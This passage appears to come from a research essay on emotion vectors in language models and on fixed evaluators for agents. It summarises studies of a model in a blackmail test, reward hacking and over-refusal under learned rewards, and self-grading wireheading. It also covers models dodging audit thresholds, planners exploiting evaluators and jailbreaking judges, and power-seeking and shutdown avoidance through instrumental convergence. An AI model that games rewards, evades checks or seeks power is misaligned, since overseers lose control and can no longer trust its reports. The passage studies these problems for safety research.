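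Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, found something similar in Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model. They steered it along three scales from −10 to 10: valence (how pleasant a state is), arousal (how intense) and dominance (how much in control). At a valence of −3, the probability of unsafe output was 52.7% lower than in the neutral state. Agents built on the model also succeeded 16.0% more often at that setting, but the model did better on easier reasoning problems with positive valence. Most of the curves were shaped like an upside-down U, so extreme settings made results worse. High dominance also seemed to make the model much safer, but the model often gave generic statements that it could not answer, so some of that gain may come from refusals.

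Steering can also damage a model's output. In the 2026 analysis *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, steering a model towards anger produced mostly garbled profanity, although steering it towards joy left its writing fluent.

A gentler method is to induce the emotion through the conversation. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, tested this with the Iowa gambling task, the card game that Elliot kept losing. They had language-model agents imagine a scene that would provoke an emotion such as anger, then play the game. On average, the emotion did not significantly affect how well the agents chose. In one small model, anger made a simple agent settle on a deck about 11 rounds earlier, but in a larger model it delayed the decision.

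The agents also learned to prefer the good decks without any induced emotion. One that kept short written notes on its strategy learned at close to the human pace. The game therefore gives little support to the argument that language models need an added emotional component to make good decisions. But Ho and colleagues didn't suppress the models' own emotion vectors, so those could still have helped.

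### How long a signal lasts, and what it attaches to

Emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage. Suppose a user says they have just put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. At the end of the message, the vectors tend to reflect the user's emotion. Just before the reply, they reflect the concern that the model is about to express. Activity just before the reply predicted the reply's emotional tone better (r = 0.87) than activity at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59). In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector first became active when the model read the executive's desperate emails. When the model writes a story, the vectors track the characters' emotions.

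Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign that Claude stays in an emotional state the way a person can stay in a bad mood all afternoon. However, a language model can use its earlier internal activity in the same conversation, so a passing signal could still have later effects.

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had models write short passages about visits to two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They then ran the text through the model again, adding a positive or negative vector during the passages about one of the zones. Afterward they switched the vector off and asked the model which zone it would continue in. The words were the same in every condition, and only the stored results of the model's earlier processing differed. In five of the seven open models tested, positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered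 zone and negative steering made it less likely. When the researchers asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed.

The value seems to attach mainly to the place. When the passages described visits by a woman called Maya instead, steering changed the model's choice by about the same amount. It also changed the model's prediction about Sam, who had never been to either zone. When Maya and the model both visited in the same conversation, the model's own visits had a modestly larger effect on its choice. A critic in a learning agent is similar, since it can rate situations without any concept of whose they are.

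Berg and Kaiser also tested versions of one model, OLMo-2-32B, from different stages of its training. The earliest version, trained only to predict text, already had an internal direction for good and bad states, but this direction had little effect on its choices. The effect emerged mainly in a later stage called direct preference optimisation, in which a model trains on pairs of answers, one of them marked as better.

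This partly answers Patel's question. Human text can supply the concept of a good or bad state, but at least in this model, the concept gained most of its influence over choices when developers trained the model on preferences. Steering can still affect a model without that training. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering produced the expected changes in all nine models tested, five of which had only learned to predict text. A model can apparently produce emotional text without using the same signal to make choices.

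### Influence without character

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that these signals influence what models do, but argues that influence falls short of character. Character in this sense is a stable, integrated set of emotional dispositions, which could be good or bad. Zare thinks it requires three further things:

- The system must have something of its own at stake, which Zare calls regulatory embodiment. A model can ignore a sentence about a low battery, but a robot cannot carry on without power.
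- It must have temporal continuity, so that past episodes change how it evaluates new ones. A person who is grateful for a favour feels an obligation that lasts. Looking up the favour in a saved log does not have the same effect unless it changes the system's commitments.
- It must have an integrated self-model that connects this history to lasting values. Instructions that the next prompt can replace do not count.

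One of Anthropic's examples comes close to the first condition. Deep into a coding session, the "desperate" vector became active when Claude detected how quickly it was using up its token budget, the amount of text it could process. But a false message about the budget might have had the same effect. To distinguish the two cases, Zare proposes testing whether a quota that really runs out reorganises an agent's planning in a way that a merely described quota does not.

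The results with Maya and Sam fit Zare's view that language models lack a strong self-model, because a signal that belonged to the model should have had much less effect on a prediction about a stranger. The lingering traces also fall far short of the second condition, because Berg and Kaiser found them only within a single conversation.

The proposed module could supply some of what is missing. Needs like those of Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals would give an agent something to lose, and a frozen evaluator would keep its values the same from one prompt to the next. But Zare warns that a self-preserving system can be dangerous and that a vicious character can be at least as stable as a virtuous one. A veto on cruelty could work whether or not the agent has a stake in its own survival, so an engineer who mainly wants good conduct might be wise to leave that stake out.

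Zare also argues that emotions are judged by how well they fit a situation, rather than by accuracy as beliefs are, so somebody has to decide what counts as fitting. Researchers can measure how active the "afraid" vector is when a user reports an overdose, but they can't tell from the model's activity how active it should be. A fixed evaluator would at least let the designers build in that judgement.

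### Whether the states are felt

None of these experiments shows that a language model feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues say so. But some parallels with animals have led researchers to take the possibility seriously. Biologists often identify an animal's good and bad states by what it works to obtain or escape. Berg and Kaiser ran a similar test on OLMo-2-32B. They steered the model while it worked and gave it one tool that applied an unexplained "adjustment" and another that cleared it.

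| Steering the researchers imposed | How often the model cleared it |
|---|---|
| Negative, full strength | about 35% of turns |
| Negative, half strength | about 21% |
| Random direction | about 7% |
| Positive | 4–5% |

The model rarely sought out positive steering. It applied the strongest positive vector to itself in 13.5% of conversations, compared with 10% when its earlier exposure had involved no steering. That difference could easily be due to chance.

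The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* reports that models show a similar tendency to end bad experiences. The researchers tested 56 models, according to Fortune (2026). They measured in several ways how far the models behave as if things were good or bad for them, and the measures agreed more closely in larger models. The Center says today's systems are not necessarily conscious.

The strongest reason for doubt is that human writing contains a lot of information about how emotions relate to one another and how they affect what people do. A model that learned to predict this writing would learn the same relations whether or not it felt anything. Steering those emotion concepts would still change its behaviour, because the model uses them to predict the next word. Asking the model does not help much. In one of Berg and Kaiser's transcripts, OLMo wrote that as an AI it had no personal experiences,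 and in the same turn it used the tool to remove negative steering. Its developers' training could have produced the denial, just as training could make another model claim to suffer.

Berg and Kaiser leave the question open, and Zare argues that researchers can study what the signals do without answering it. But the question could become more pressing if engineers add a module. Zare thinks uncertainty about a system's welfare would become more urgent if the system were given deep stakes in its own condition and a lasting self-model. A designer who built in distress to make an agent careful would then have to consider that the distress might be real.

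### Adjusting the signals or adding a module

Developers can adjust the inherited signals in several ways. One is to steer a model while it runs, although results from Mythos Preview suggest that they would have to know which emotion suits the task. Adjusting the signals could also interfere with what the model understands. For example, the "afraid" vector helps the model represent the danger of an overdose, so permanently turning it down might make the model react too casually to one.

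Monitoring is less intrusive. Anthropic suggests watching for spikes in vectors such as "desperate" and checking the model's output more closely when they occur. One vector could give warning in many situations, an advantage over a list of specific forbidden acts. But Anthropic warns against training models to suppress emotional expression, because the underlying signals might remain and the model might learn to conceal them.

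Anthropic also proposes changing the original training text by adding more examples of people who stay composed under pressure and are warm without losing their boundaries. This would shape the signals where they first form, but nobody has shown that it works. Later training seems to be an imprecise way to change them. In Sonnet 4.5, it made "broody" and "gloomy" more active and "enthusiastic" less active, which was presumably not the aim. In Mythos Preview, it left most emotion vectors about as active as before.

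Some designs combine inherited signals with a separate component. *Emotion2Skill* (2026) reads the model's emotion vectors and uses them to help choose among an agent's stored skills. It doesn't change the signals or add a new standard of good conduct. *EmoDistill* (2026) trains a separate skill that picks which emotion a negotiating agent should express, for example in a dispute over a debt. The skill learns from the outcomes of earlier negotiations, so the agent uses emotion as a tactic and is given no reason to care about the debtor.

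Unlike the inherited signals, a fixed evaluator would apply a standard that somebody has chosen and that does not change with the mood of the text. It would add to those signals rather than replace them, and how well the two worked together would depend on where engineers put the evaluator. If it supplied the training reward, it would probably work partly through the inherited signals. Berg and Kaiser describe another 2026 experiment, by Han and colleagues, in which vectors extracted from rewarded and punished behaviour on a neutral task aligned with positive and negative emotion concepts. If that result is typical, a module that rewarded honest programming might also change how the "desperate" or "calm" signals affect behaviour in other tasks, and those changes would remain even if the module were removed after training.

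The evaluator could stay separate from the model, as part of the planner's objective or as a veto, but a desperate model would still be proposing the plans. If an evaluator that penalised cheating rejected a bad shortcut, the rejection might make the model more desperate and lead it to propose another. The engineers would need to test the evaluator with the model under that kind of pressure, since good results on ordinary tasks would be little evidence that it works there.

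The evaluator may have the same weakness, because engineers often use a language model to grade behaviour, and such a grader would have its own emotion vectors. If bliss can move an activity up by 212 points when Claude compares its options, a cheerfully worded plan might get a better score than the same plan in plain language. Freezing the grader would stop it from learning, but its emotion vectors would still respond to every plan it read.

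## How a planner can exploit or outgrow the fixed evaluator

If a grader scores cheerfully worded plans too highly, the error matters little while the agent rarely encounters such plans, but it matters more once a planner searches for them. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) explains how this could go wrong in LeCun's design, though he starts with drives that work exactly as intended.

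### Hunger, pain and curiosity

LeCun's suggested drives include avoiding a low battery, avoiding pain and exploring new things. Byrnes argues that each would give a capable agent a reason to gain power over people. A robot that realises people might not want to recharge it could charm them into doing so, or get into a position where it no longer has to ask. It would have similar reasons to seek power if people might hurt it or fail to give it enough new things to explore. AI safety researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence. Agents with very different goals benefit from the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and stopping anyone from changing what they want. In the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example, even a robot that only wants to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

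This incentive is stronger the further ahead the agent plans. A playground robot that simulates only three moments ahead has little use for power, but an agent that plans years ahead could find it very useful.

Byrnes argues that leaving these drives out may not work, because curiosity may be indispensable and the goals people want to give an agent, such as designing a better solar cell, create the same incentives. He also considers the reply that we should simply treat AIs well, since people feel hunger, pain and curiosity and still make perfectly good colleagues. But people also have other drives, including kindness and a wish to follow norms. Sociopaths feel hunger and pain too, but being kind to them doesn't reliably make them kind in return, and they may cooperate only as long as it benefits them.

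In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), Byrnes accepts that laws and markets would at first give AIs a reason to cooperate, but he expects this to end once AIs can take what they want by force. He adds that a mixture of goals is no safer than a single goal unless the mixture includes concern for people. An evaluator therefore needs working social drives that are strong enough to override its other drives when they conflict.

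### A film of smiling faces

Byrnes had to guess how LeCun would build the social drives. He imagines a robot that moves about, perhaps at random, and records video. People rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby are joyful, whether the robot has company, whether someone is praising it and whether someone is in pain. Engineers combine the ratings, counting pain as negative, and train a network to predict the combined score. They then freeze this network, which Byrnes calls the Prosociality Score Model, and put it in the intrinsic cost.

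Drugged people who kept thanking the robot would score very well, which is the bliss-maximising outcome again. The robot could also score well without people. Suppose the playground robot's plan C is to watch a looping film of smiling faces. The evaluator gives this plan 1.0 for joy and 0 for pain.

| Weight on pain | Plan A (rough game) | Plan B (gentle game) | Plan C (film) |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 2 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
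| w = 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

The film scores highest at either value of w. Engineers can't fix this by adjusting w, because w weights pain and the film contains none. In the training frames, the smiling people were happy, so training didn't require the network to distinguish smiles from happiness.

Byrnes imagines that the robot starts making its own films and discovers that certain strange textures score even better. This is harmless until the robot realises that people might want to turn the film off.

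Byrnes sees two separate generalisation problems. The evaluator has to extend its scores from the labelled frames to everything the robot will perceive. The critic has to extend its estimates from experiences the evaluator has already scored to plans nobody has tried. In both cases the new inputs may be out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training examples. The evaluator can correct the critic's mistake after the agent carries out a plan, but that is too late if the plan was to escape or rewrite the evaluator.

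The planner makes both problems adversarial, because it searches for inputs on which the scores are wrong. As with a veto applied to many plans, even a rare error becomes likely to occur after enough plans. If one plan in 10,000 gets a falsely excellent score, a robot that considers 9,000 plans at random has a 59% chance of finding one. A real planner could find one sooner, since it concentrates on plans that resemble its best ones so far. Byrnes suggests imagining a clever person with years to practise getting high scores from a language-model judge. He expects her to end up with a very effective jailbreak, a form of words that makes the judge misbehave.

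A commenter on Byrnes's critique objects that LeCun's evaluator receives the world model's summary of a scene, not the raw video. The summary might represent the film as a film, which would let the evaluator distinguish it from a real child. Byrnes agrees that this could help with the evaluator's errors, but it makes labelling harder. If someone feels physically good but is distressed, the right label may depend on which of the two the agent is thinking about, and people can't easily tell that from the summary.

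### Longer searches, worse plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured what happens when a planner searches for longer. In one of their simulated tasks, the agent must go through a door in a wall to reach the place shown in a picture. In each round, the planner evaluates 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and looks for new ones near those. After every round, the researchers carried out the planner's current plan to see whether it worked.

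| Rounds of search | Plans that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

The predicted score kept improving while the plans got worse. The scoring rule only compared the predicted scene with the goal picture. The errors were in the world model, which predicted that the agent would reach the goal when it ended up on the wrong side of the wall. So even with a perfect evaluator, a planner could still exploit the world model's mistakes.

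Tian and colleagues tried 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the figure was at most 8%, so longer search doesn't always do serious damage. Worryingly, the model's own predictions were little help in detecting these failures. On the wall task, the predicted cost distinguished failed plans from successful ones about as well as guessing.

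### Training against a learned evaluator

An evaluator used as a training reward faces similar pressure, because training strengthens whatever scores well. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small language models against reward models and checked the answers with two stronger reward models, which stood in for true quality. They measured how much of the improvement was empty:

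empty share = 1 − (gain in true quality / gain in reward)

The empty share is the fraction of the reward increase that is not matched by an increase in true quality. If the reward rises by 1 and true quality by 0.4, the empty share is 0.6. By the end of training, the empty share was between 0.41 and 0.66. True quality stopped improving but did not collapse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a penalty that kept the models' answers close to their earlier ones.

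The models' faults depended on which reward model they were trained against. Neither reward model reliably distinguished true answers from false ones, but one gave higher scores to confident details and the other to a show of diligence. Models trained against the first invented details about nonexistent studies, towns and other things in 97% to 100% of tests, a modest increase on the 83% to 95% range before this training. The second reward model had a much larger effect. Models trained against it left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, compared with 10% to 21% before, and usually explained how to look the answer up instead. One type of model answered 35% of these questions correctly before this training and 2% after.

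The models also tended to agree with a user's wrong suggestion, but training did not make this worse. The reward models neither penalised nor favoured the habit. This suggests that an evaluator is more dangerous when it wrongly rewards something than when it overlooks something. A robot may neglect lonely people if its evaluator ignores loneliness, but it has a reason to seek out smiling faces if its evaluator overrates them.

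Over-optimisation can also do much more damage. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's reward rose during training while its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only four earlier mistakes. Its answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

An imperfect evaluator doesn't always cause this kind of decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer. That error doesn't change the ranking, so picking the best of several answers works just as well. The harm comes from errors that favour particular behaviours the agent can find.

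Byrnes leaves today's language models out of his strongest claims because he thinks they choose their actions mainly by imitating people. Similarly, the penalty in Wang and colleagues' experiment, which keeps a model close to its earlier answers, is useful only if those answers were fairly sensible. An agent that learned everything from reward and search would have no sensible earlier behavior to stay close to.

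### Frozen scores and changing concepts

In LeCun's design, the evaluator never changes but the world model keeps learning, so the evaluator's inputs can change meaning. Suppose the world model describes each scene with a list of numbers, and the seventh is high when a child is in pain. Engineers train the evaluator to penalise a high seventh number, then freeze the evaluator. A year later, the world model describes children better, but the seventh number now mostly tracks how loud they are. As a result, the robot avoids noisy games and overlooks children who are quietly in pain.

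Byrnes raised this problem in the comments on his critique and said he didn't understand how LeCun's arrangement would work. Engineers could keep the evaluator's inputs stable by giving it its own frozen perception system. But the planner needs scores for imagined futures, and the world model's representations of those futures keep changing. The system would have to keep translating them into a form the evaluator can use, and that translation could also introduce errors.

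Engineers who instead keep retraining the evaluator face the other side of the dilemma about when to stop correcting an agent's labels. Byrnes calls this the "visceral reaction updating dilemma" in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. A visceral reaction is the agent's immediate sense that something is good or bad. If the robot's reactions kept updating, every showing of the film would reinforce its liking for films.

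Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, says that leaving such reactions fixed is like building on shifting sand. In one of his examples, an agent that values helpfulness wonders whether to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith, which would be helpful in some senses but not in others. A person would keep consulting their own feelings until they reached a view, but an agent whose reactions no longer update may have nothing comparable to consult. Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because a phrase like "human flourishing" is close to a synonym for "good". When they ask whether some strange future counts as flourishing, they use their whole moral sense without noticing.

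One commenter doubted that AI would do so much worse, since language models already draw on their training to reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases. The commenter also argued that much of human morality comes from culture, because for most of history people felt little compassion for slaves whose suffering they saw every day. If that is right, learned concepts might extend to new cases better than Byrnes fears, though they would depend heavily on what the agent learned from.

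Byrnes prefers continued updating partly because he wants the AI to advise people before anyone deploys radical new technology, which would delay some unfamiliar situations. But he admits that an agent could change its concepts a great deal just by thinking about philosophy. He also hopes that an agent with good values would take care to preserve them. This hope, like Hinton's, depends on getting the values right first.

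### Looking away, and other kinds of tampering

An agent can also interfere with the evaluator or its inputs. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats kept stimulating their own brains through electrodes instead of seeking ordinary rewards such as food.

LeCun forbids any modification of the intrinsic cost, but that doesn't protect its inputs. In the rough game, the child's arms begin to hurt at the third moment. If a robot with w = 2 looked away just then, its evaluator would register neither joy nor pain, and the total cost of the game would fall from −0.1 to −0.4. The robot would still choose the gentle game, at −0.5, but by a much smaller margin. A comment on Byrnes's critique compares this to a leader who forbids anyone to mention the atrocities he has ordered. The learned predictor in Byrnes's account of social feelings is partly meant to close this loophole,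 since the agent would still believe that the child was in pain even after looking away.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) tested what happens when an agent controls its own score. Africa and Ting trained two language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on summarising news, classifying film reviews and doing simple sums. After each answer, the model graded itself. In one version of the experiment this grade was the reward, and in another the reward came from an outside measure.

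When one model's reward for summaries was the grade it gave itself, that reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an outside reward, its accuracy was about 0.20. When the models no longer controlled their reward, they almost stopped inflating their grades on the sums and film reviews. On summaries, the gap between grade and accuracy fell only from 0.92 to 0.55, so most of the original gap was ordinary overconfidence.

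Africa and Ting also proved that tampering always earns more than honest work under certain conditions. If honest work earns at most 0.8 per step and tampering always earns 1, the agent gains at least 0.2 by tampering, however much it discounts the future. The proof assumes that the agent can always tamper and loses nothing by doing so. Their experiment met those conditions because the model only had to write a higher number, so it is weak evidence about how hard an agent would work to gain control of a well-protected evaluator.

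An agent might not want to tamper. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), also by Byrnes, describes someone who loves the moon and hears that a villain is about to blow it up. This person wouldn't choose to be tricked into thinking a paper circle on the ceiling is the moon, because they judge the trick by their present values and it wouldn't save the moon. Similarly, a planner that checks whether children will be happier has no reason to choose the film, but one that looks for the highest evaluator score does. A designer therefore needs to know which of these the planner is doing. A commenter on the post adds that people fool themselves this way all the time.

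Judging by present values can also lead an agent to remove a good drive. If the pain term has never been active, a critic that learns only from experience has learned nothing from it, and the agent may see no reason to keep it. Byrnes warns that a self-aware agent might delete such a term before it was first needed. People sometimes change their own rewards too, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant. LeCun's design has some protection because its evaluator also scores imagined scenes. The robot could therefore register that an injury is bad without causing one, provided it imagines the injury before it deletes the term.

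### Slow updates and frequent checks

One remedy for drift is to let the evaluator change, but very slowly. A commenter on Byrnes's critique proposes that engineers update it only between versions of the AI, with caution and oversight, and also slow changes to the world model so that people and monitoring tools can keep up. The commenter thinks an AI's most general concepts should perhaps change little over any five-year period. This seems sensible for a household robot, but it would severely limit an AI scientist, whose job is to find new concepts. It also wouldn't stop a robot from discovering the film in its first week.

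More frequent corrections can catch such mistakes sooner. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

Wang and colleagues tried random audits during training. In an audit, the more reliable reward models replaced the ordinary one, and the model being trained lost points if its ordinary score was much too high. For the same average penalty, frequent small penalties worked better than rare large ones. Raising the audit rate from 2% to 20%, while making each penalty a tenth as large, improved the models' win rate in quality comparisons by about 4 percentage points.

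Auditing only suspicious answers was no more efficient per audit than auditing answers at random. Slightly more answers than expected also fell just below the threshold that would have triggered an audit, an early sign that models can learn to avoid a predictable check. Audits are useful, but they require a judge who is better than the evaluator. A parent could easily be that judge in the playground, but it is less clear who could judge the plans of an AI that understands more than its auditors do.

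### Drives that can be satisfied

Designers could also make drives satiable, as in Henry and colleagues' scheme, where repeating a behaviour eventually gives it negative value. Suppose the robot gets no extra credit for joy above 0.5. The film's cost then rises from −1.0 to −0.5, the same as the gentle game's, so the robot no longer prefers the film but doesn't prefer the child either.

Uncertainty makes the film more attractive again. A real child might enjoy the gentle game a lot or a little, say 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. The average is still 0.5, but with the cap the good outcome counts as only 0.5, so the game is worth 0.35 on average. The film reliably gives the full 0.5. A planner with a satiable drive can therefore choose a reliable fake over a real person whose response is uncertain.

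Henry and colleagues suggest that even generosity has a healthy limit, because an agent that gives too much runs out of resources. But a robot whose wish to help was satisfied after helping five injured children would have no reason to help the sixth. Drives that can be satisfied make most sense for things like charging a battery, where continuing past a certain point is useless.

A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 notes, citing work by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley, argued that a risk-averse AI would take a small, certain payment over a gamble on seizing power. If it values the payment at 0.9, ruling the world at 1 and getting nothing at 0, it would prefer the payment to a 50% chance of a successful takeover. Byrnes replied that the same caution could make the AI a flatterer. If people would accept its honest advice only 40% of the time but would always pay for pleasing advice, it would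 give the pleasing advice. Risk aversion may reduce the danger of a takeover, but it doesn't make the AI honest about problems that people can't check for themselves.

### Limits on the search

The results on the wall task suggest stopping the planner early. But Tian and colleagues found the best stopping point only by carrying out the plans, which is easy in a simulator but risky with a child. They also tried keeping every action within the range seen in training, which raised success on the wall task from 39% to 52% but lowered it on two other tasks, because familiar actions can still combine into a sequence that the model predicts badly.

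Their own remedy worked better. A small network infers which movements would have produced the predicted scenes, and any mismatch with the movements in the plan counts against the plan. With this check, success on the wall task rose to 76% after all 30 rounds. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time in the tests. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes retraining the world model on the sequences that the planner tries, so that fewer of them are unfamiliar to the model.

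Both methods make predictions more accurate, which a gentle robot needs in order to foresee pain. But neither would rule out plan C, because only the evaluator is wrong about it. The world model correctly predicts that the robot can play the film and that the faces will be smiling.

A broader limit is to penalise any plan that is unlike the training examples. Byrnes sees some promise in this but thinks the obvious versions would stop an AI from learning new things or doing research. He finds that unacceptable because he wants an AI inventive enough to help defend the world against other, dangerous AIs. The limit seems acceptable for a playground robot, since few parents would mind if it played only games that people had already tested. Penalising unfamiliar plans could also rule out the film, along with many other unexpected plans.

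### Motives about conduct

So far, the evaluator has scored only the scenes that a plan leads to. Byrnes suggests in *Reward Function Design* that an agent could also care about what happens along the way. He describes a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another and ends up with the one he started with. The customer is wasting money if he cares only about which pizza he eats, but not if he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth.

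For an AI, Byrnes proposes scoring each plan both on its result and on how well it fits the idea "the humans will remain in control". A plan to seize power now and hand it back later would not fit that idea, though it would satisfy an agent that only wanted humans to end up in control.

This addresses instrumental convergence more directly than the other remedies. Power helps an agent achieve almost any result, but the agent can't keep people in control throughout by seizing it. This could also help with the playground robot, because a rule against substituting a recording for the child in front of the robot would exclude plan C no matter how high the film scored for joy.

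But the agent still has to recognise which plans leave people in control, and it can get this wrong, as with any other judgement. A planner under pressure to get results would search for plans that technically meet the definition without leaving people in control, such as asking them to approve decisions they don't understand. Its concept of control could also drift as the agent learned more about how people make choices. Engineers would have to train this part of the evaluator on whole courses of action, since a single frame rarely shows who is in control. The people labelling those examples would also have to agree on when persuasion becomes manipulation.

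## Whether the module would only encode its designers' preferences

If the labellers can't agree on when persuasion becomes manipulation, someone at the company has to decide. Building an emotional module would involve many decisions like this, so one objection is that the module would encode its designers' preferences, which they would merely call human values. Designers do largely control which emotions to include, how much weight each one gets, whose reactions the evaluator learns from, and when to freeze the result. But that doesn't mean the module would encode *only* their preferences. Technical limits, data about other people, and accidents the designers know nothing about also shape it.

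### Which emotions to include

Byrnes proposes copying only parts of human emotion. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he points out that human social instincts have also produced teenage angst, bloodlust and status-seeking. He would leave out Provocation Reward and Schadenfreude Reward (pleasure at an enemy's suffering). He argues that an AI without spite could still stand up to bullies, because it could work out that stopping them helps the victims it sympathises with. He also sees no use for lust, play or the wish to be feared.

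A designer makes these choices, but they aren't arbitrary, since Byrnes gives reasons that other people can check. He even accepts that an AI might need a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training, to understand spiteful people.

Choosing whom the AI admires is harder to defend. Byrnes finds it convenient that programmers could pick the people whose approval the AI wants, whereas parents can't stop their teenagers from admiring terrible people. But a company could pick its chief executive as easily as a panel of thoughtful people from many countries.

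Byrnes's favourite plan is to build a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", an AI that would try to work out how the world can survive dangerous AI, then tell people its conclusions. He sees the same trait in himself, and asks whether he is "narcissistically drawn" to building an AI in his own likeness. He thinks something like that probably plays a part, though he attributes it more to the comfort of the familiar. He also argues that designers can use their experience of people to predict how a human-like temperament might fail. He adds that, if his assumptions about the future are right, he has understood the problem of surviving dangerous AI better than anyone else, so the same trait might help an AI that has to work on it.

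The second argument answers the objection poorly, because it uses the designer's own beliefs to justify copying the designer's temperament. Byrnes's argument against ordinary helpfulness is better. Most people don't think it kind to keep arguing with someone who would rather agree to disagree, so an AI that took pride in being helpful in the usual sense would tend to tell people what they wanted to hear. Byrnes overrides a common preference, but for a reason that many who hold it might accept.

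Designers also have less control than the objection assumes. Byrnes says he doesn't know how to specify in detail what kind of future an AI would want. For an AI that would act on its own, he says the best he could do is give it modified social instincts and let it decide. If Barrett is right about human emotions, there is no detailed innate list of emotions for designers to select from.

### How much weight each emotion gets

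Designers have to choose how strong each drive is as well as which drives to include. In the playground example, a single weight determines whether the rough plan A or the gentle plan B is chosen. Making the module "human-like" doesn't settle what that weight should be. Byrnes thinks innate drives differ in strength from person to person, and that this explains much of the variation in personality, so a designer who copies people still has to decide which people to copy. Technical arguments rule out only the extremes, such as sympathy strong enough to lead to the heroin drip.

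Designers could set the robot's weight on pain by asking parents whether they prefer the gentle game or the rough one. The two plans tie when the weight is 1, so a parent who prefers the gentle game has a weight above 1. With enough comparisons of this kind, designers could estimate each parent's weight. Suppose the estimates for three parents are 0.5, 0.8 and 5. The average is 2.1, which makes the robot gentle. The median is 0.8, which makes it rough, as two of the three parents would prefer. Although all the data came from parents, the designers decided the outcome when they chose how to combine it. They might have a good reason to use the average, for example if the third parent's child has fragile bones, but they would have to notice that they were making a choice and explain it.

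A dial on the robot would let each family set the weight for itself. That works well when the person who sets the dial also lives with the result. In the playground case, though, the child would get sore arms from a setting the parent chose.

### What people agree on

If people everywhere reacted alike, it would hardly matter whose reactions an evaluator learned from. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched anthropologists' records of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting property. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, an island group in Micronesia, where one anthropologist reported that people admired open theft as a show of dominance.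 Seven other passages about Chuuk described respect for property as good.

The method made agreement somewhat easier to find. A passage that merely mentioned "family loyalty" counted as approval of helping relatives, and the records contained evidence on an average of only 4.4 of the seven behaviours per society. Even so, the researchers found no society that considered any of the seven bad overall, which is good evidence that some moral values are very widely shared.

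However, many of these shared values would be unwelcome in a robot. In the researchers' scheme, helping relatives includes avenging their deaths, and helping one's group includes favouring its members and going to war for it. Kindness to strangers, which designers presumably want most, is not on the list. The records often praised sharing, but Curry and his co-authors often couldn't tell whether people meant sharing with family, friends or anyone. If a designer included only the values that all these societies approve of, the robot might be brave, loyal and vengeful but have no particular attitude to strangers.

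Agreement about values also doesn't settle what to do when they conflict. Curry and colleagues noted 18 further cases of conflict between the seven, half of them between helping family and helping the group. Suppose a robot allocates places at a village nursery, and its owner's nephew is at the bottom of the waiting list. The villagers might all value both family and community and still disagree about who should get the next place.

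### Where people differ

In the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2018, players chose whom a driverless car should spare when it was about to crash. Players in 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions. Around the world, they tended to spare people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. But the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The players were volunteers, many of them young, educated men, so the results don't represent whole populations. They still suggest that people can share a preference but differ in how strongly they hold it.

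Designers might also have good reasons to reject a preference that most people share. In 2017, a German government commission on automated driving ruled out choosing victims by age, but an evaluator trained on the Moral Machine data would learn to do so.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) suggests that making a separate module for each country would miss much of the moral disagreement between people. In its survey, 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries said which answers they would prefer from a language model. The answers varied along two dimensions that social scientists use to compare cultures. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and obedience, to secular ones, and the other runs from emphasizing economic and physical security to emphasizing self-expression and tolerance. People within each country differed considerably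 on both dimensions, but on the everyday questions tested, the dimensions explained little of the difference between countries.

### The values that language models bring along

Engineers would probably build a trained evaluator on top of a language model, and that model would bring its own leanings. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, summarise early studies in which models' answers most resembled opinion in the United States and Protestant Europe. They then tested four newer models against data from 40 countries in the World Values Survey, a long-running study of what people believe. They placed the models and the countries on the same map, with two cultural dimensions as its axes.

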